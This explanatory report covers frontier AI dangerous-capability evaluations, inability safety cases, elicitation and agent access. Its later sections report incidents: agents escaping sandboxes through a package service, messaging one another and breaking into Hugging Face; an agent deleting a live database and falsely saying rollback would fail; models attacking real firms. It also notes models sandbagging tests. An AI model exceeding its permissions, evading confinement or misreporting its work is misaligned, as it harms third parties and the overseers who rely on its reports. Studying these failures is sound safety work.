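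*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the September evidence, also agrees that the model was probably below the novel-weapons threshold. Its main complaints are that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of the biology results, although outside evaluators had examined the model for other risks. A second group of experts would be the obvious check on a conclusion that depends so heavily on expert opinion.

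### Attacks on simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test than biology, because an evaluator can build a network, let the model attack it and see whether it gets in. AISI calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Another, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system.

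Until early 2026, no model could finish either range. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024 completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones, and Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 in February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no special skill from the person running the test.

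In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones. In AISI's tests, a newer version of the model also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help.

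| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Most human specialists would charge more than that for five hours of work.

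These results don't measure how likely the same model is to break into a real company. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, which is the right way to measure capability, but the versions available to the public have those safeguards. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start on Zero Energy. The older ranges are small networks on which the attacker already has initial access. AISI points out that they have no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy is harder, but no security team was watching it either.

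On a monitored network, a model would have to avoid detection, and separate results suggest that this is a weakness. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model averaged 100% success on isolated tasks in simulated network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws. On evasion tasks it scored 52%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. The large improvement between those two models on Zero Energy therefore probably came from other skills, and an alert security team might still stop many of the attacks. But many organisations have no such team, and an attacker who pays about $50 per attempt can afford to fail often.

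Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but in OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra had broken through a hardened browser and operating system. The two may have tested different versions of the model or meant different things by "hardened". But experts can often draw more capability out of a model than a standard test does, and an evaluator who had seen only Irregular's result might have underestimated what Astra could do.

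The absence of defenders matters less when a model fails, because a model that cannot get through an undefended network is very unlikely to get through a defended one with the same tools and budget. Easy tests are therefore most informative about weak models. AISI had to build a harder range, Zero Energy, because strong models had begun to pass the easier ones.

### Scores that mislead

The virology question set shows how a score can overstate practical skill. Expert virologists averaged 0.221 on it, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. But when Anthropic asked some of its staff with scientific training to design a harmful agent with the model's help, reviewers rated the plans as only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the protocols and in practical matters. The staff also found that they needed their own expertise to ask useful questions, a part of the difficulty that a multiple-choice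 test removes by providing the questions.

Another test of the same model may have understated its ability. The company Dyno Therapeutics built a task that involves modeling and designing RNA sequences, and gave it to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. It told them to spend no more than two to three hours. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens.

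The two sides of this contest have unequal budgets. According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a million tokens cost only about $50, while two to three hours of a scientist's time cost between $300 and $750 at the wages the review assumes. A well-funded weapons team would have no reason to stop at $50. The review recommends raising the token limit or showing how the score changes with more computing. If the score is still rising at the highest budget, the test has not measured the model's best performance.

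### Judging a published evaluation

Anyone who reads a developer's or an institute's test results can ask five questions about them.

- What is the threat model? The evaluation should name the actor and the obstacle that the test stands for. A high score in "biology" could refer to a novice's trouble in the laboratory or an expert team's need for new ideas, and these bear on different thresholds.
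- What is the baseline? Results for people without the model are best, followed by results for an older model on the same test. A participant's opinion that the task would have been impossible without AI is much weaker.
- How many attempts were there? For an automated test this means runs, and for a human one it means people or teams. Sixteen people who work in four teams produce only four plans.
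- How hard did the evaluator try to get the model's best performance? Look for a version that does not refuse, good tools, and results at more than one computing budget.
- Which result, named in advance, would have counted as crossing the threshold? If the evaluator named none, check whether the same developer used similar words about its previous model, and how much the scores have risen since.

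## Arguing from failed tests to an upper limit

A model that fails a dangerous-capability evaluation may still be able to do the dangerous thing. It might have succeeded on the next try or with better tools, and the test might have been harder than the harmful act itself. To conclude that the model can't do it, the developer needs an upper limit on the model's ability, with a stated confidence that the model does not exceed it.

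Other industries present such claims in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the format to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. AI developers have mostly relied on the inability argument, a kind of safety case in which they argue that a system is safe in some respect because it cannot do what the harm requires.

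### The argument and its premises

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, broke the inability argument into six claims. Slightly condensed, it has five premises:

1. Causing the harm requires certain tasks.
2. A model that cannot do the test tasks cannot do those tasks either.
3. The evaluators tested the model at or near its best.
4. The model failed.
5. Nobody will improve the model enough to pass before the next test.

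If all five premises are true, the model cannot cause the harm, or help anyone cause it, until the next test. None of the premises involves a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues want the argument to hold even for a model that anyone can download, so a developer who can establish the premises need not worry about users who get round the model's refusals.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument to hacking. In its example, an attacker with some technical skill but no security expertise wants to break into critical national infrastructure, which requires finding a flaw in software and then exploiting it. The evaluators therefore choose two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. They also measure how well a cybersecurity apprentice does on both. If the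 attacker with the model still does worse than the apprentice, the developer can claim that the model does not raise such people to the next level of skill.

Nobody can test every kind of attack, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest ones. If the model cannot help with those, they reason, it is unlikely to help with anything harder. This inference would be safe for people, but models can do better on harder tests than on easier ones. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the model solved about 21 of 45 software problems that represented a lower threshold, just short of the pass mark. It beat most of the pass marks on a harder set for a higher threshold.

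Goemans and colleagues list other ways their argument could fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model happens to be bad at. Tests also don't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of, so the developer has to monitor for these after release. Monitoring may not catch misuse of an open-weight model in time.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If an evaluator is 95% sure of each of the five, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is only 77%. To be 95% sure of the whole argument, the evaluator has to be about 99% sure of every premise. (A false premise doesn't make the model dangerous. It only means that nobody has shown it to be safe.)

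### What a run of failures can show

The fourth premise looks like the safest, since somebody watched the model fail. But they watched a limited number of attempts.

Suppose that a model makes 60 independent attempts at a hacking task and fails every time. If its true success rate were 10%, the chance of 60 failures in a row would be 0.9 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 1 in 560. A rate of 10% is therefore very hard to believe. If the true rate were 5%, the chance would be 4.6%, which is unlikely but hardly astonishing. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The upper limit, p, after n failures is therefore the solution of:

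(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is roughly p = 3 ÷ n

If all 60 attempts fail, the upper limit on the success rate is about 5%, with 95% confidence. The true rate may well be zero, but the evaluator cannot claim that on this evidence.

A model that fails all 60 of its tests could still have a 5% success rate. An attacker who used it to make 50 independent attempts at that rate would have a probability of 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, of getting in at least once.

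To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 50 tries has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the evaluator would need about 2,900 failed runs and no successes. That is about 58 failed runs for each of the attacker's tries. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest break-in to Zero Energy cost about $50 in computing. At that price, the attacker's 50 tries would cost $2,500 and the evaluator's 2,900 runs would cost about $145,000. A large developer can afford this for one task, but a threat model usually involves many tasks.

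Real test runs are also rarely independent. METR runs each of its tasks six times. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If 60 failures come from six runs at each of ten tasks, the last five runs at each task may add very little information. If they add none, the evaluator has in effect seen ten failures, and the upper limit rises from 5% to 26%.

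The attacker's attempts may be just as similar to one another. Fifty attempts on a network that the model can never enter will all fail. But an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can try fifty different networks.

Repeated tries are most useful to someone who can recognise a success. A hacker knows at once when an attack has worked, but a novice with fifty protocols for making a virus cannot tell which one is right, and checking even one might take weeks in a laboratory.

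*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) measured how much this feedback matters. Models could submit repeated answers to the same question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects. This raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points when they learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. Sixty failures are therefore less reassuring about hacking than about biology.

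### Getting a model's best performance

The third premise depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance in a test. Evaluators can write better prompts, supply tools, train the model further or give it more computing time. They can also build a scaffold, a program around the model that organises its work, for example by storing its notes and prompting it to fix errors.

METR found in 2024 that, for some agent tasks, differences in elicitation can be larger than differences between versions of a model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which cites that result, argues that a capability claim that omits the elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. More recent measurements by Anthropic and by McFadyen and colleagues show how much the gains from elicitation vary.

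| Change | Test | Gain | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that tells Opus 4.6 to use its tools more and be thorough | SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 0.6 points | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's own scaffold in place of a generic one, for GPT-5.2-Codex | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.2 points | Anthropic |
| Experimental scaffold for Opus 4.6 | Making a low-level program run faster | More than double, to a 427-fold speedup | Anthropic |
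| Nearly twice the tokens, average of six models | SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.3 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Ten times the tokens, average of six models | FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 11.7 points | McFadyen and colleagues |
| About 80 times the tokens, average of six models | Humanity's Last Exam | 11.9 points | McFadyen and colleagues |

Changing the scaffold raised GPT-5.2-Codex's score by more than the 5.6 points gained from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark. The average for mathematics comes from only 12 problems, and results varied widely between models.

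Whether a model passes a capability test can depend heavily on elicitation. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, but less than half that with the standard one. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours of an expert's work, so the model reached that threshold only with the experimental scaffold. An evaluator who had only the standard scaffold would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't reach it.

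Computing time is the easiest of these to test properly, because the evaluator can plot the score against the budget. If the curve flattens at a low score, more computing of the same kind probably won't help. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve flattened like this on The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated networks. But on a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the scores of all ten models AISI tested were still rising at the limit of 50 million tokens, so those scores are lower limits on what the models can do.

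A flat curve for one model is also weak evidence about the next. On Cybench, another hacking benchmark, most models stopped improving after about 50 tool calls, according to *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), but DeepSeek v4 Flash was still solving new tasks after more than 800. An evaluator who stopped every model at 50 would have badly underestimated DeepSeek v4 Flash, even though the results for most of the other models would have been nearly right.

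There is less evidence on groups of agents. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with several shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on plain questions and worst on tasks in which the model has to keep working in one environment, such as a computer system. However, these attempts were separate, while a team can divide the work and share what it finds, so a developer that expects people to use its model in teams of agents has to test such teams.

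Further training is the most demanding check. Clymer and colleagues call supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of the task, the gold standard for an inability argument. A model that still fails after this training probably lacks the ability. This isn't certain, because the examples may be too few, or the model may be able to do the task in a way that nobody demonstrated. A government's hackers may also have better examples than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws.

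Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model does worse on purpose, its failure is not evidence that it lacks the ability.

### Improvement after the test

Even perfect elicitation measures only what people know how to get from a model on the day of the test. The fifth premise is about what they learn to get from it afterwards.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how large such improvements had been. They sorted the techniques into tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training, and compared them by how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. Most techniques improved performance as much as using more than five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using more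 than twenty times. Any further training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

One of their cases is Toolformer, a small model that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much computation. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% as much computation as its original training.

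These estimates are old and rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from other researchers' published results, and many of the gains applied only to narrow tasks. Developers now build tool use and step-by-step reasoning into their models before release, so adding them again would achieve less. But people keep finding new techniques, as Anthropic's experimental scaffold shows, and most are cheap enough for a small group to develop.

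### Choosing a safety margin

Developers can allow for what they have missed by leaving a safety margin between the model's measured ability and the level that would be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task to see how large this margin is. If evaluators know only that a model failed to carry out a full cyberattack, they can't tell whether it failed at the first step or the last.

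The margin has to cover elicitation methods the evaluators didn't try, new techniques that appear before the next test, and measurement error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts expect a model to give attackers serious help once it scores 60% on a set of hacking tasks. The evaluators tried only one scaffold, and on similar tests a better one has added up to 7 points. They will test again in six months, and in past six-month periods new techniques have added up to 10 points to existing models' scores. Measurement error could have lowered the score by another 5. These add up to 22 points, so the developer should treat the model as safely below the threshold only if it scores under 38%.

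Adding the worst cases is cautious because they are unlikely to happen all at once. A developer that finds 38% too strict can justify a smaller margin by trying more scaffolds or testing again after three months.

The right margin also depends on who the attacker is and how the model is released. Goemans and colleagues accept less elicitation effort when the threat model involves unskilled people, who are unlikely to build an elaborate scaffold or train the model further. The hardest case is an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it if a later test goes badly, so the margin has to cover every improvement that anyone makes for as long as people use the model.

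Some real margins have been thin by these estimates. A single typical technique from Davidson and colleagues' list would have used up most of the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy, at least on tasks the technique suited.

A developer can also make a margin look wider by moving the pass mark. In its virology trial, Anthropic had said that an average of fewer than 4.5 critical errors out of 18 would be an important sign of rising capability. In February 2026 it lowered the mark to 1.8, saying this better represented the difficulty of turning a complex protocol into laboratory work. Participants who used Claude Mythos Preview later averaged 4.3 errors, which is below the old mark but far above the new one. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since one critical error can ruin a protocol, but the change was also convenient for Anthropic and came shortly before a model would have crossed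 the old mark.

### How Claude Opus 4.6 outgrew its tests

An inability argument depends on tests that the model fails. Anthropic had almost run out of such tests by February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so high that it can no longer measure how good they are.

METR had the same problem. It put the model's 50% time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled human that long. But *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

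The upper end was so high because METR had too few tasks that the model could not do. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had just doubled the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or longer, but only to 31 out of 228. Of the 19 software engineering tasks in the set that take more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. METR had already reported in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* (December 2025) that it had too few long tasks to set a confident upper limit for that model. It now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

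The true figure could also be lower than 12 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that Opus 4.6's estimate falls by 40% without the publicly available tasks. So METR had good evidence that the model could do several hours of skilled work, but very little evidence about the upper limit of its ability, which is what a release decision mainly depends on.

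Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. The model reached most of the scores below which Anthropic would have ruled this out, and the company said that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence. The hacking tests could no longer show an upper limit either, because Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each task.

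Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to scaffolds and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Its final result was that none of the 16 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher, even with those improvements.

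METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. One of the five respondents never directly said that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk, which could have biased the result, although METR had no reason to think Anthropic applied strong pressure. The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide the model's safety level, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

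The most serious fault was that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic would still have reported none out of 16. A 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold is far too high to rule out that it has.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. To its credit, Anthropic was open about most of this, calling its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and its position a "gray zone". But its conclusion was probably right for reasons it had not shown.

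### What could replace fixed benchmarks

Some evaluators argue that what happened with Opus 4.6 will happen everywhere, and that fixed benchmarks are ceasing to provide upper limits. Models now saturate a new benchmark within about a year. Each replacement has to be harder, so it costs more and takes longer to build, and models may saturate it before it is finished. One evaluator predicted in early 2026 that if progress continued at the same rate, by mid-2027 no benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in a leading model.

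The prediction looks sound for hacking, since two OpenAI models have already beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. But the argument is about the best models, and an old benchmark can still set an upper limit for a weak model. This is why METR's draft policy for less advanced developers starts with benchmarks.

Developers can still build harder tasks. To measure how long humans need for 50 new 32-hour tasks, having two people attempt each one would take 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than $1 million. That is a lot for an academic group but not for a leading developer. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation that trained GPT-4, which is now an old model. A hundred specialists could do the 3,200 hours in about a week, but designing the tasks and checking that the grading works are harder to speed up. Developers should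 probably start on the next set of tasks before models pass the current one, just as they start on their next models in advance.

Uplift studies have no top score, so they avoid saturation, but they are too slow to keep up with new models, as AISI's five-month trial showed. If last year's model gave novices a lot of help, this year's almost certainly does too, but a finding that last year's model gave them none sets no upper limit on how much this year's might help.

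Expert judgement is quick, and experts notice things that tests miss. Users of Opus 4.6, for example, reported that it lacked taste and struggled to revise its plans. METR recommends that Anthropic survey more people, word the questions neutrally and offer an answer such as "<1% chance", or let people give any percentage. These changes would take almost no effort, but they would not show whether staff can judge such things at all. METR is sceptical, because its own trials showed how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their work. A company could test this by asking its staff to predict results that will soon be known, such as the new model's score on an unfinished benchmark, and publishing how accurate the predictions were.

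Outside assessors can correct for a company's interest in a convenient answer, and with access to its private evidence they can also catch errors, as METR did. But they cannot make up for tests that don't exist. METR accepted the conclusion about Opus 4.6 partly because the public had already used the model for months without disaster. Nobody has that evidence when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

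Developers can also fall back on the first stage of their usual testing, which compares the new model with one they have already assessed. In May 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. This is a reasonable way to save effort, but the weaker model's upper limit is then only as well supported as the stronger model's, and the method can't set a limit for the strongest model.

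For hacking, harder tasks are still the best of these replacements, because a computer can grade them and evaluators can run them thousands of times. For biology and AI research, developers will have to rely more on judgement, so they should put much more work into how they ask for it.

All of these methods assume that the model is below the threshold. If it isn't, better measurement will only show that sooner. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early cases would rest on inability and that later ones would need other arguments, because models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds. If a model has the dangerous capability, its developer must instead show that nobody will be able to use it to cause unacceptable harm, which depends on the system's permissions and safeguards.

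## Accounting for what the system is allowed to do

Once a model can do something dangerous, the harm it can cause depends on its access. Access matters for weak models too, since even an incompetent system can do serious damage if somebody puts it in charge of a power grid. A company deciding what to let an agent do therefore has to consider the agent's competence and access together.

### Four combinations of competence and access

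An agent in a company's accounts department could have any of the four combinations in this table.

| | Narrow access | Wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Low competence | It drafts payment reminders, which a clerk reads before sending. Its mistakes waste the clerk's time. | It pays invoices from the company's bank account. Its mistakes cost money until somebody notices. |
| High competence | It checks a copy of the ledger on a machine with no network connection. It can do little harm as long as the isolation holds. | It runs payments, payroll and supplier contracts. Its mistakes are rare but can be very expensive. |

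In the top row, harm comes from mistakes, so it falls as the agent improves. In the bottom row, mistakes are rarer, but a skilled agent could do a lot of deliberate harm, either because a thief takes control of it or because it acts against its owner's intentions.

Companies seldom leave an agent where it started. They give it a small job, see that it does well and trust it with more, so better performance tends to bring wider access. The average harm from mistakes is:

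expected harm = number of actions × error rate × damage per error

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month and gets 5% of them wrong, and each error does $100 of damage. Its errors cost the company $5,000 a month. Its successor gets only 0.5% wrong, so the company trusts it with 10,000 actions a month, including some where errors are far more expensive. The average damage per error rises to $2,000, so the monthly damage rises to $100,000.

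Both agents make 50 errors a month. The better one does 20 times as much harm because its errors happen where more is at stake. To bring the harm back down to $5,000 with the same access, it would have to make only one error in every 4,000 actions.

The company may still be right to use the better agent. If each action is worth $20, the first agent brings in $20,000 and causes $5,000 in losses, while the second brings in $200,000 and causes $100,000 in losses. But the losses may fall on suppliers or employees who get none of the gains.

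The formula can also give the same average loss for an agent that loses small sums every day and one that will probably lose nothing but has a small chance of emptying the account. For severe harms, the company needs to know the worst the agent could do, which may go well beyond what it is officially permitted to do.

### What a model can reach

People can mean several things when they ask what a model can do, and Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, gave three of them separate names. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any tools and permissions at all. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the access it has. Its reachable capabilities also include whatever it could do after using its present access to get more. (Their word for access is "affordances", which also covers how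 many people use the system.)

Suppose the accounts agent can read the department's email but has no permission to make payments. Making payments is outside its contextual capabilities. But if someone once emailed the bank password to a colleague, the agent could find the password and use it to make payments anyway.

Wider access doesn't change a system's absolute capabilities, but it increases the other two kinds. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend an audit of any decision that would widen a system's access, such as connecting it to the internet or releasing it to many more people. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that advanced systems might also gain access by manipulating poorly informed users into granting it.

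Access has another dimension, which is how much an agent may do before a person looks at its work. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose five levels of autonomy:

- Level 0: the system only responds to direct prompts.
- Level 1: it uses tools within a single turn, and a person confirms their use.
- Level 2: it carries out plans of several steps, with human checkpoints.
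- Level 3: it works for long periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world.
- Level 4: it can acquire resources, create further agents or change how it is deployed.

Toh and Jain would restrict systems at the top two levels more tightly than they would based on test scores alone, because autonomy multiplies the consequences of a malfunction or misuse. A person might catch a level 2 agent's wrong payment at the next checkpoint, while a level 3 agent might make the same wrong payment every day for a month.

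The levels describe supervision and indicate little about the stakes. A level 3 agent that sorts holiday photographs is less dangerous than a level 1 agent that helps to run a power station, so Toh and Jain rate the seriousness of the domain separately. Operators can also be mistaken about an agent's level, because a capable agent may be able to act at a higher level than the one they chose.

### Mistakes with wide permissions

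In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, which he was able to recover.

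Deleting a database takes little skill. The agent could do it because it had permission to write to the live database, and because the freeze was only a chat instruction that no software enforced. Replit later began automatically separating development databases from live ones. With that separation, an equally careless agent would have deleted only test data.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an agent that was good at one part of its job and bad at another. In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's domain name. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its intended target, found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported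 that the model had also deleted records.

The model had recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the model could reach it and the names matched. The model almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Confusing two organisations with the same name is an ordinary mistake. Here it led to a break-in because the model had an open internet connection that nobody had meant to give it. Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. According to its prompt, the model had no connection, and the prompt set no limits on where it could look.

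### Agents that got out of their test environments

Opus 4.7 could not have attacked a real company from a machine with no internet connection. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet from test machines that were supposed to have no connection.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym on several models, without the safeguards its public products have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access, and was not supposed to communicate with the others. But the agents could install software packages through a shared internal service, which downloaded the packages over its own internet connection, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents found flaws in this service that let them send requests to the internet through it, and they also used it to leave one another messages.

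Many of the agents had tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they looked for a way to cheat. They broke into Hugging Face and ran code on dozens of servers there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.

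An OpenAI security alert led to their discovery on 19 July. One of the company's teams had noticed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access, as early as late May, but the staff who dealt with a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI then quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible, delayed its largest training runs, and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its research systems.

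In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, the agents' contextual capabilities were limited to a sandbox and a package service, but their reachable capabilities extended to another company's servers. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before relying on it, but the sandbox failed because the models could find and combine flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about.

So limits on access work only if the model is not capable enough to get around them. A developer who argues that a model is safe because it is confined is also claiming that it cannot break out, which requires the same kind of evidence as any other inability argument. Such evidence is now scarce for the strongest models, since two of them have beaten Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Confinement may still slow such a model down and give monitors time to notice, but a developer should not count on it to set an upper limit on harm.

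OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the Opus 4.7 runs. In another Anthropic incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but it then reasoned that everything around it was simulated.

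In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had believed what the prompt told them. It revised this view in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. When Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now calls its models' reasoning biased and their behaviour reckless. It also believes none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

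Both judgements can be right. The missing isolation was the easier fault to correct, but the recklessness would matter in any system with a real internet connection, which many useful agents need.

AISI gave its agents internet access to match what a human attacker would have. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

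### Erratic failures and consistent ones

A capable agent can go wrong by doing the same wrong thing every time or by behaving unpredictably. The remedies differ, so it would help to know which to expect as models improve.

Statisticians separate the two by splitting error into bias and variance. Suppose an agent should quote customers a price of $100. One agent quotes $110 every time. Another quotes $90 half the time and $110 the other half. Both are always wrong by $10, so they have the same average squared error, 100. The first agent's error is all bias, the distance between its average answer and the right one. The second agent's average is exactly right, and its error is all variance, the scatter of its answers around that average:

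error = bias² + variance

first agent: 100 = 10² + 0

second agent: 100 = 0² + 100

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of models' error that is variance, which it calls "error-incoherence". This share is 0 for the first agent above and 1 for the second. Most of the experiments ran each model at least 30 times on the same question or task. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety.

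Variance made up a larger share of the models' errors when they reasoned longer or took more actions. This can't be due only to harder questions taking longer, because the pattern also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more erratic on the hardest ones.

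Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to include what they call industrial accidents, caused by unpredictable misbehaviour, and think consistent pursuit of a wrong goal is less likely. Their evidence is limited. The commercial models they tested date from 2025, the Qwen3 models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. The method also requires a defined right answer, and often there isn't one when an agent has to decide how far to go to complete a task. Error-incoherence measures the erratic share of a model's error, not the amount, so it can rise even while the model makes fewer mistakes, both erratic and consistent.

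The incidents of 2026 only partly fit the prediction. Some of the results look erratic. In most of AISI's runs the agents did nothing unsanctioned. One of Anthropic's research models stopped an attack when it identified its target as real, but it carried on in most replays, so the good outcome may have been luck. Other results look more consistent. When Anthropic recreated Mythos 5's situation in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also pursued the same goal for days.

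A company can reduce variance by combining answers from several copies of a model, which Hägele and colleagues found makes errors less erratic. The average of many quotes from the second agent would be close to $100, but the first agent's average would still be $110 however many copies the company asked. Narrower access limits the damage in both cases, so it is the safer choice when someone doesn't know how a model will fail.

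### Many copies at once

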